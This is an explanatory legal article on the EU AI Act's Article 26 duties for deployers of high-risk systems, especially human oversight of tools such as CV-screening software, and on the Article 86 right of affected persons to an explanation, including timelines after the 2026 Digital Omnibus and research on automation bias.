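# The EU AI Act's duties for deployers and the Article 86 right to an explanation

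## Who is bound, which systems are covered, and from when

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, bans a few practices outright, and sets strict rules for a larger class of "high-risk" systems. Most of those rules apply to the companies that build the systems, but two provisions concern organisations' later use of them on people. Article 26 sets out the organisation's duties, including assigning oversight to competent people. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Both apply alongside an older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts automated decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

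The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, and postponed them. According to its recitals, this was because of delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 86, which leaves some doubt about whether the right to an explanation already applies.

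### Provider, deployer, affected person

When an employer buys software to screen CVs, the software company is the provider, because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The employer is the deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional activity. The recruiter who reads the scores is neither provider nor deployer. The employer may make that recruiter the overseer under Article 26, but the legal duty stays with the employer.

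The job applicant is the affected person. Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define the term. Under Article 2, the Act covers affected persons located in the Union, and under Article 86, the person who can claim an explanation is someone subject to a decision that the deployer takes based on the system's output.

One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, an employer that builds its own screening tool and uses it in-house under its own name is both provider and deployer. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used in the Union.

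### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that are regulated by the laws listed in Annex I. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems, except those in critical infrastructure. The employment area includes tools that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, such as CV-screening software.

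A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind, as shown in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A line in the terms of service does not decide the classification by itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Merely excluding a use does not help if the provider's own examples promote it.

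This matters for employers that use general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a supplier has clearly and consistently ruled out using its chatbot for recruitment, and a personnel department uses it to score CVs anyway. In the same draft, the European Commission points to Article 25(1), under which a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. These are much heavier than any in Article 26.

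Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to fit the system into at least one of four cases:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
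- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A program that converts CVs into a uniform layout probably qualifies as a narrow procedural task, but one that ranks applicants does not, because under the last sentence of Article 6(3) an Annex III system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring a candidate's suitability fits this definition closely. A tool that only extracts years of experience from each CV and sorts by that number is harder to classify. Its provider could call this clerical work, but an employer that reads the list from the top is using the number to measure how well each person would do the job. If the provider designed the tool for that use, it looks like profiling too.

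The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give national authorities the documentation on request. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) objects that these exceptions invite companies to argue their way out of the high-risk class, which also removes the right to an explanation. The profiling rule weakens this objection for the software that matters most to job applicants and borrowers, since most of it evaluates individuals. The objection is stronger for systems that influence a decision without profiling anyone, because the affected person's right to an explanation then depends on the provider's own classification.

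The draft guidelines address human oversight, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note on them. The structure of Article 6 strongly suggests that a provider or deployer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by keeping a human involved. Classification follows from intended purpose, and none of the four cases is merely that a human takes the final decision. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight removed a system from the class, this requirement would stop applying as soon as anyone complied with it. So an employer whose recruiters look at every CV before rejecting anyone is still using a high-risk system. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, human involvement can determine whether the article applies.

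The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. They are also late, as Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also listed a separate set for 2026, on the obligations of providers and deployers, but it is unclear whether that set has come out. The amended Article 96 now requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, but it sets no deadline and does not mention Article 86.

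### How the right to an explanation entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated the companies that make and use AI but gave individuals no rights or remedies, including no right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions, and expected documentation and traceability to help people seek redress for the rest under existing law. Parliament, the Council and the Commission added the right during their three-way negotiations, and it was in the text that Parliament approved in March 2024. It drew little discussion at the time, which may partly explain why it does not fit closely with the rest of the Act, including the timetable.

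### When the rules start

Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and then lists exceptions. Article 111 adds later dates for some older systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Chapters I and II: scope, definitions, AI literacy, the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties |
| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws |
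| 2 August 2026 | Everything to which Article 113 gives no other date |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 6 and 26 are both in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, so the Article 26 duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the employer with the screening software.

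The start date for Article 86 is harder to establish, but on the wording, the right to an explanation has applied since the general date, 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, places the article in Chapter IX. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the same date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, supports this reading in general terms, stating that the Omnibus does not move the date of any obligation it does not specifically address. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also supports it in general terms. The change in drafting points the same way. The old Article 113 delayed Article 6(1) together with "the corresponding obligations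 in this Regulation", a phrase wide enough to cover a duty in any chapter, but the Omnibus replaced that phrase with three named sections.

On the other reading, the Article 86 right has no effect until 2 December 2027. The right concerns decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until that date. The European Commission leans this way in its draft guidelines, which describe the delay as covering Article 6(2) "and the corresponding obligations", but it wrote that in May, before Parliament and Council had adopted the final amendment. *The EU AI Act* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, also says the obligations of deployers of Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and a duty to explain a decision is naturally one of those obligations.

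These statements all concern groups of provisions. Nobody seems to have argued the point for Article 86 specifically since the amendment, so it is fairer to describe the sources as leaning one way than as forming two camps.

A court could decide either way on whether the Article 86 right applies before December 2027. One argument for the earlier date is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public, and that "high-risk" is only a label for the systems on it. But the exemption in Article 6(3) is also postponed, so if the list alone decided the matter, the right would cover more systems before December 2027 than after it, including CV formatters. A deployer also needs information from its provider to explain what a system did, and the provider's duty to supply that information is in one of the postponed sections. In favour of the earlier date, the reasons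 for the delay (missing standards and unready authorities) have little to do with an employer telling an applicant why it turned them down.

### Systems already in use

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to "operators" of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before a cut-off date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, and the Commission's draft guidelines still use that date. The amended text refers instead to "the date of application of Chapter III". This wording is slightly imprecise, since the chapter's sections start to apply on different dates, but for Annex III systems it must mean 2 December 2027.

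Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so it can also cover units sold later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also notes this. If the vendor sells its first copy of the screening software in November 2027, an employer that buys the same version in 2029 still benefits. For private deployers, the exemption has no fixed end date and lasts until the design changes significantly, which recital 177 of the original Act equates in substance with a "substantial modification". The definition of that term refers to changes that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee. An older system may never have had such an assessment, so there will be arguments about which software updates count.

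Providers and deployers of systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems do not change. A town council that screens applicants with an ordinary commercial product may not know whether this deadline applies, because the test is the product's intended use and the council is only one of many customers. Components of the EU's own large databases listed in Annex X must be brought into compliance by 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

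The exemption very probably also removes the duties in Article 26. The Act defines "operator" to include deployers, and the sentence on public authorities brings deployers back under the Act "in any case", which would make little sense if the exemption had never covered them. Recital 39 is almost entirely about providers and certification, but a recital cannot override the article it explains. Whether the exemption also removes the right in Article 86 is a separate question.

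It is less clear whether Article 111(2) also suspends the Article 86 right. The obvious argument that it does is that a right to obtain something from the deployer has no effect if the Act does not apply to the deployer. However, Article 111(2) suspends the Act only for operators, and affected persons are not operators. Article 2 also lists them separately from deployers. This second reading protects applicants better, but it requires a right to survive when nobody owes the matching duty, and the text does little to explain how that is possible.

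The answer also affects the dispute about dates. Every Annex III system in use today was on the market before 2 December 2027. If Article 111(2) applies to Article 86, it exempts the deployers of all those systems for now, even if Article 86 formally began to apply in August 2026. A job applicant rejected in October 2026 would therefore have to establish both that the right has started to apply and that the exemption does not cover it.

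## What Article 26 requires of the people who oversee the system

Article 26(2) requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these four conditions, so the deployer has to work out how much of each is "necessary" for a given system. The Omnibus did not change the article. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy that predates the amendment, has the same wording as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. For the employer with the CV-screening software, what the duty requires depends partly on what the software company has built.

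### What the provider has to make possible

Article 14 sets the oversight requirements for the system itself, which the provider must meet. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds them into the system, where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a built-in measure could hide a screening tool's score until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion. The tool's instructions could also tell the employer to have a second recruiter reread some of the rejected CVs. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, likewise says that the provider is responsible for the oversight tools and the deployer then assigns the people.

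Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
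- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 does not require a second person to verify the output of systems used for recruitment or benefits.

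Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The employer can decide which recruiters do the work and when. It cannot drop the second reading if the provider's instructions require one, because Article 26(1) obliges it to follow those instructions.

The case is harder when the provider asks for too little. Suppose the provider writes only that "a human should review the results", and the employer gives the job to an untrained intern. The employer has probably breached Article 26(2), which is a separate duty and doesn't limit "necessary" to what the provider requests. The employer could argue that Article 26(3) refers to the measures "indicated by the provider", and that it knows less about the software than the provider does.

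### Competence and the weaker duty on AI literacy

Under the recital on deployers (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*), competence includes "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The words "in particular" imply that competence covers other things too, most obviously knowledge of the work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, offers no legal interpretation but supports the need for such knowledge on practical grounds. An overseer may need to know radiology to check a system's reading of MRI scans, or finance to check credit scores.

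An employer could therefore fail by assigning oversight to an IT administrator who understands the software but can't judge a candidate. It could also fail by choosing an experienced recruiter who judges candidates well but reads a score of 80 as an 80% chance of success, when the score only ranks candidates.

The Omnibus weakened the related duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

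An employer would have only a weak argument that this lowers the standard for overseers as well, because the new sentence limits only "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires overseers who *have* the necessary competence. A general course on chatbots may therefore satisfy Article 4 for the sales team but not Article 26(2) for the recruiter who reads the scores.

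### Training

Article 26(2) lists training separately from competence, so a recruiter's twenty years of experience should not count as both. The Act sets no curriculum, number of hours, test or refresher interval. Under Article 14(4), overseers are expected to understand the limitations of the particular system, so an online module that never mentions that system would probably not meet the training requirement.

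The EDPS suggests that adequate training would cover how the system works, examples of its past failures and how to respond to them, the steps for accepting or rejecting an output, and whether to watch more closely for false positives or false negatives. The examples of failure matter most for countering automation bias, which direct exposure to failures during training reduced in research the EDPS cites. The EDPS also describes inadequate training in the Basque Country, where judges and police used a tool that predicts severe partner violence, reportedly often without enough training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed them uncritically.

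### Authority

Authority is the easiest condition to define, because under Article 14(4) an overseer should be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation". A recruiter who may only add a comment to the system's ranking lacks this authority.

It is less clear whether the formal power to override a system is enough when using that power is risky for the overseer. Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A prohibition would clearly breach Article 26(2). Discouragement probably would too, but it is harder to prove, so an authority would have to look at override rates, appraisal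 criteria or internal emails.

In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. This partly results from the freedom that Article 26(3) gives deployers, and a deployer can fix it by naming the overseer in its own records. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma draws on experience as a compliance consultant and writes that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that trigger intervention and the route for escalating a problem.

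### Support

Article 26(2) requires that overseers have the necessary support, but recital 91 doesn't mention it, so support has the least guidance of the four conditions. It is better read as whatever overseers need to use their competence, training and authority, above all time, information about the case and backing from management. For example, a trained recruiter with full authority to override the system cannot oversee it properly with only ten seconds per CV. On this reading, a technical help desk alone is not enough, though a deployer could argue that it is.

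The Act sets no minimum time for review, and a single figure would make little sense. The EDPS observes that checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Performance targets can also keep staff from using the time they are formally allowed. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A European deployer that ran oversight this way would fail to give its staff the support Article 26 requires.

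### The duties around the overseer

The rest of Article 26 gives overseers better material to work with and determines what happens when they find a problem.

Some duties arise before the system is in use. Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. Public authorities must comply with registration rules and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Deployers must use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires. Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. This assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight. In November 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft template for it,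 which runs until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

The deployer must make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls the data. It must also monitor the system according to the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. For example, a recruiter who notices that the software keeps marking down women can correct each ranking, but the employer may have to stop using the software, so the recruiter needs somebody to report the pattern to. Once the deployer has identified a serious incident, which can include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental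 rights, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

The deployer must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the software company hosts the logs, the company must keep them for the same minimum period under Article 19. The deployer must also cooperate with the authorities.

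Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the system. The job applicant would learn that the employer uses screening software, but this provision does not require the employer to say who oversaw it or whether anyone overruled it.

Article 26(10) has separate rules for police who identify suspects from recorded images or other biometric data. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, and may not rely solely on the system's output for a decision with adverse legal effects.

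### A caseworker with sixty files

Suppose a benefits office uses a high-risk system that flags recipients who may no longer be eligible. A caseworker reviews 60 flagged files in an eight-hour day, which leaves eight minutes per file if they take no breaks. The caseworker needs a manager's consent to overrule the system.

The example does not give enough facts to judge whether the caseworker has the competence and training that Article 26 requires. The caseworker would have to know benefits law, understand what a flag means and know which kinds of case the system tends to get wrong.

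Authority is the clearest problem. The caseworker needs the manager's approval only to disagree with the system, so the manager holds the power that Article 14(4) describes. The office could reply that it has assigned oversight to both of them, which Article 26(3) seems to allow, but then the manager also needs the competence, training and time. The manager also sees only the files on which the caseworker wants to disagree, so if the caseworker wrongly accepts a flag, nobody with authority looks at the file. It would be much easier to defend a rule that sent a second reviewer a sample of all decisions, whether they agree with the system or not.

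Whether eight minutes is enough support depends on the files and on how rigid the quota is. If 45 files need only a four-minute check, the other 15 can have 20 minutes each, which may be adequate. If every file has conflicting income records, eight minutes is almost certainly too little. The consent rule makes this worse because the caseworker has to find time to persuade the manager, but can accept the flag in no extra time.

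The office therefore probably breaches Article 26(2) by not giving its overseers the necessary authority. If many of the files are complex, it probably also fails to give them the necessary support. The Polish job centres had much the same problems, with heavy workloads and managers who hindered overrides.

### Whether assigned humans catch errors

All of this assumes that a person who meets the four conditions will catch at least some of the machine's mistakes. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested part of that assumption in a 2023 experiment on hiring and lending, and published its full report in January 2025. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives the design and main results.

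The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

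Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well one of their choices had performed. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

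Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Still, the AI's modest influence, repeated in the same direction over many choices, was enough to change who got the job or the loan. An overseer who looks at one pair at a time is unlikely to notice this, so the power to override single outputs does little to prevent it. To detect it, the employer would have to compare results across many applicants.

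The experiment is weaker evidence about overseers who fully meet Article 26(2), because its participants had a warning but no real training on the system, and no employer had told them when to intervene. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The JRC's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

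HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a newer University of Washington experiment with a similar result. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI recommendations. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. This was also a laboratory result, because the researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

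More direct evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Professional competence alone is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent automation bias. Field data is harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but agreement would also be high if the system were good.

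### Objections to relying on oversight

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are largely unable to do the checking such policies expect of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The EDPS similarly worries that organisations will test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, also warns that human oversight "is not a blanket solution".

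The best reply is that under the Act, human oversight cannot replace quality. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, so a provider cannot excuse a bad screening tool by saying that recruiters will correct it. This answers the point about legitimacy better than the point about evidence, because Article 26 does not require deployers to find out whether their overseers catch errors, and Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight arrangements.

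Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), object that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although design and working conditions also cause the bias. They also doubt that the law can readily enforce awareness. The JRC result gives this some support, since a warning about discrimination did not stop the generic AI from influencing people. One reply is that Article 26(2) covers working conditions by requiring that overseers have authority and support, even though it does not name automation bias. A market surveillance authority can examine a quota of 60 files a day or a rule on managers' consent without having to prove what the caseworker was aware of.

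Another danger is that the overseer gets blamed for other people's failures. The EDPS compares this with aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor training or badly designed controls. The Act addresses this fairly well because Article 26 places the duty on the deployer. A benefits office that gave a caseworker too little time to oversee the system cannot meet its own duty by disciplining the caseworker.

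In earlier work, which the EDPS summarises, Laux proposed "institutionalised distrust", meaning that institutions should design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased. Laux's proposals include written justification for using a system, rotating overseers, collective decisions and publishing test results. An obvious objection is that a second reviewer for every file could double the benefits office's staffing costs for this work.

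There are easier ways to check whether an overseer is catching errors. Some airport scanners insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tell the screener at once whether they spotted them. The benefits office could similarly mix files with known errors into the caseworker's queue, provided that it removed them before anyone lost a payment. Article 26 does not require this, but the share of planted errors caught would be much better evidence of the caseworker's competence than a training certificate.

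## What Article 86 entitles a person to be told

Even good overseers miss some errors, and then the affected person may be the only one with a reason to look for them. Article 86(1) gives that person a right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. They must cover the part that the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the resulting decision. The text published by the AI Act Service Desk sets five conditions:

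- the deployer has taken a decision to which the person is subject;
- it took the decision on the basis of the system's output;
- the system appears in Annex III, other than under critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly;
- the person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Whose decision, and how much the output must matter

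An employer that scores applicants and rejects some of them clearly takes the decision. The condition is harder to apply when one company runs the system and another acts on the result. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score with AI, and a phone company refuses a customer a contract because of it. The phone company takes the decision but may not be the deployer of the system, and the agency that uses the system doesn't refuse anyone. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a business manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social affairs ministry, treats the score as a preliminary decision, so the customer can probably claim an explanation from the agency. The Court of Justice has reasoned similarly about credit scores under the GDPR. But the agency can explain only the score, so the customer may still not learn why the phone company set its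 cut-off where it did.

The words "on the basis of" in Article 86 set no threshold for how much the output must matter. Recital 171 is stricter and describes a decision "based mainly upon" the output. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant after giving the software's score about a third of the weight and relying otherwise on the CV and a reference. The article seems to cover this rejection, but the recital does not.

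The article should prevail, because a recital cannot narrow the provision it explains. The deployer must also explain the system's role, which suggests that the role can vary. AlgoSoc makes this argument and concludes that the right covers systems from "merely advisory to fully determinative". The more cautious Austrian manual includes decisions made by humans, but says the output must not play a subordinate role. An employer could argue that "on the basis of" is vague enough for a court to use the recital as a guide.

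Many recruitment cases would meet either test. If software ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top 40 CVs, the ranking decided the outcome for the applicant in 212th place. If the employer interviewed and then rejected the applicant in 12th place, that applicant has a weaker claim, because the ranking helped them and the rejection may rest entirely on the interview. Applicants usually don't know which of these happened, so if a deployer denies relying on the output, they will find it hard to contradict without the deployer's records.

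### Which systems and effects count

The exclusion for critical infrastructure covers safety components in, for example, road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. A household that loses power because one of these components shut down part of the grid has no claim under Article 86. Credit scoring is in a different part of Annex III, so a household refused an electricity contract because of an AI credit score may have a claim.

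The decision must also concern the person who asks. The Austrian manual gives the example of emotion recognition in marketing. A company that uses it to choose which customers see a betting advertisement takes decisions about individuals. If the company only analyses customers' reactions to improve its service in general, it probably doesn't.

A legal effect creates, ends or changes a legal position. A job applicant has no right to the job, so a rejection may have no legal effect, but it can still affect the applicant in a similarly significant way. AlgoSoc expects courts to borrow the meaning of these terms from the GDPR, whose recital 71 gives online recruitment as an example. The manual presumes that only negative effects count, so a borrower whose application succeeds cannot demand an explanation. It recommends a broad reading in doubtful cases, which should include a loan approved at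 an unusually high interest rate.

The last condition depends on what affected persons themselves "consider" to be harmful. Whether the effect is significant remains an objective question, but the applicant does not have to prove that the employer violated a fundamental right. Requiring proof would be circular, because an applicant who suspects discrimination needs the explanation to find out whether it happened. AlgoSoc suggests that the condition probably refers to the Article 6(3) exemption for low-risk systems. That reading would make the condition largely redundant, since exempt systems are not high-risk. A court might still expect the applicant to name a right that is at least plausibly affected, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

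### Exceptions

Under Article 86(2), the right does not apply to uses of AI for which EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, provides exceptions or restrictions. The Act does not list these exceptions or restrictions. Policing is an obvious candidate, because telling suspects why a system flagged them could ruin an investigation. An exception must follow from law, so an employer cannot create one by signing a confidentiality clause with its software supplier.

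Paragraph 2 is awkwardly drafted for laws that only limit an explanation. Read literally, it means paragraph 1 "shall not apply" even where a law only lets the police withhold one source of data. Removing the right only as far as that law requires would make more sense, but paragraph 2 lacks the words "to the extent", which paragraph 3 uses for overlaps with other EU laws.

### An answer to a rejected applicant

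The system's role includes what it produced, at what stage, and what the staff did with the result. The "main elements" are those of the decision, so they include the recruiter's reasons as well as the factors behind the software's output. The employer can leave out minor factors because only the "main" elements are required, and nothing in the wording suggests that the employer must hand over source code. But the article concerns "the decision taken", so a general description of how the software works is not enough.

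Suppose an applicant for a payroll job asks why the employer turned them down, and receives this answer:

> We use AI-assisted software to support our recruiters. A member of staff reviewed your application, and we decided to proceed with other candidates.

This says too little. It confirms that the employer used AI but not what the software did, and it gives no reason for the rejection. The following answer would probably suffice:

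> The software compared your CV with the job description and gave it 41 points out of 100. We interview applicants with 60 or more. Your score was low mainly because the software found no payroll certificate and only two of the five years of payroll experience we ask for. A recruiter read your CV, agreed that you did not meet these two requirements, and did not change the result.

An applicant with seven years of experience can now see that the software, and then the recruiter, misread the CV. The applicant would need evidence beyond the letter to show whether the software disadvantages women or older people.

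More technical detail would not necessarily improve the letter. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) complains that people get either a bare statement that AI was involved or formulas and weights with no link to their situation. He would also require a legal justification, meaning reasons the decision-maker can defend under legal and social norms, whatever calculation produced the result. For example, "age contributed 40% towards the rejection" describes a calculation but leaves out whether the lender was allowed to count age. Górski writes about credit, where he considers a different EU law decisive, but his point also applies to recruitment. Article 86 only partly supports his demand, because it requires the employer to give its main reasons but not to show that they were lawful.

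### What an explanation must enable

Under Recital 171, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC builds on this purpose in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from January, which argues that an explanation must let consumers recognise possible violations and decide what to do about them. In BEUC's view, it should cover the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data used, any other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. BEUC also wants it to help people identify breaches of the Act itself, such as a lack of effective human oversight.

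The list of inputs fits Article 86 well, since an applicant cannot spot a misread CV without knowing what the software read. A duty to reveal breaches is harder to derive from the words "main elements of the decision". An employer that discloses that a recruiter spent ten seconds on the CV has described part of the procedure and exposed weak oversight, but Article 86 does not clearly require this disclosure.

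BEUC also asks for guidelines telling deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, defined time if they refuse. Both would be new. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and does not specify whether it must be in writing, whether the deployer may charge for it, or how long the person has to ask. The applicant still has reason to ask early, because deployers may have to keep a system's logs for only six months, and after that the employer may no longer be able to reconstruct the score.

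### Whether deployers know enough to explain

MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, an article by the Leiden legal scholar Simona Demková, objects that Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider knows how the system works inside, but Article 86 does not mention the provider. In Demková's example, an immigration officer refuses a travel authorisation after using ETIAS, the EU's system for screening travellers who do not need a visa. The officer explains that an ETIAS search led to the refusal and that someone checked the output manually. Demková thinks this would most likely satisfy Article 86, although the traveller would learn nothing useful for a defence. The officer alone could not tell whether discriminatory profiling had produced the result.

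Demková's first point probably underestimates the article. The officer's answer describes the system's role but gives no element of the decision, such as the risk the system flagged, so it resembles the first letter to the job applicant. The second point is stronger, because an officer cannot pass on information they have not been given.

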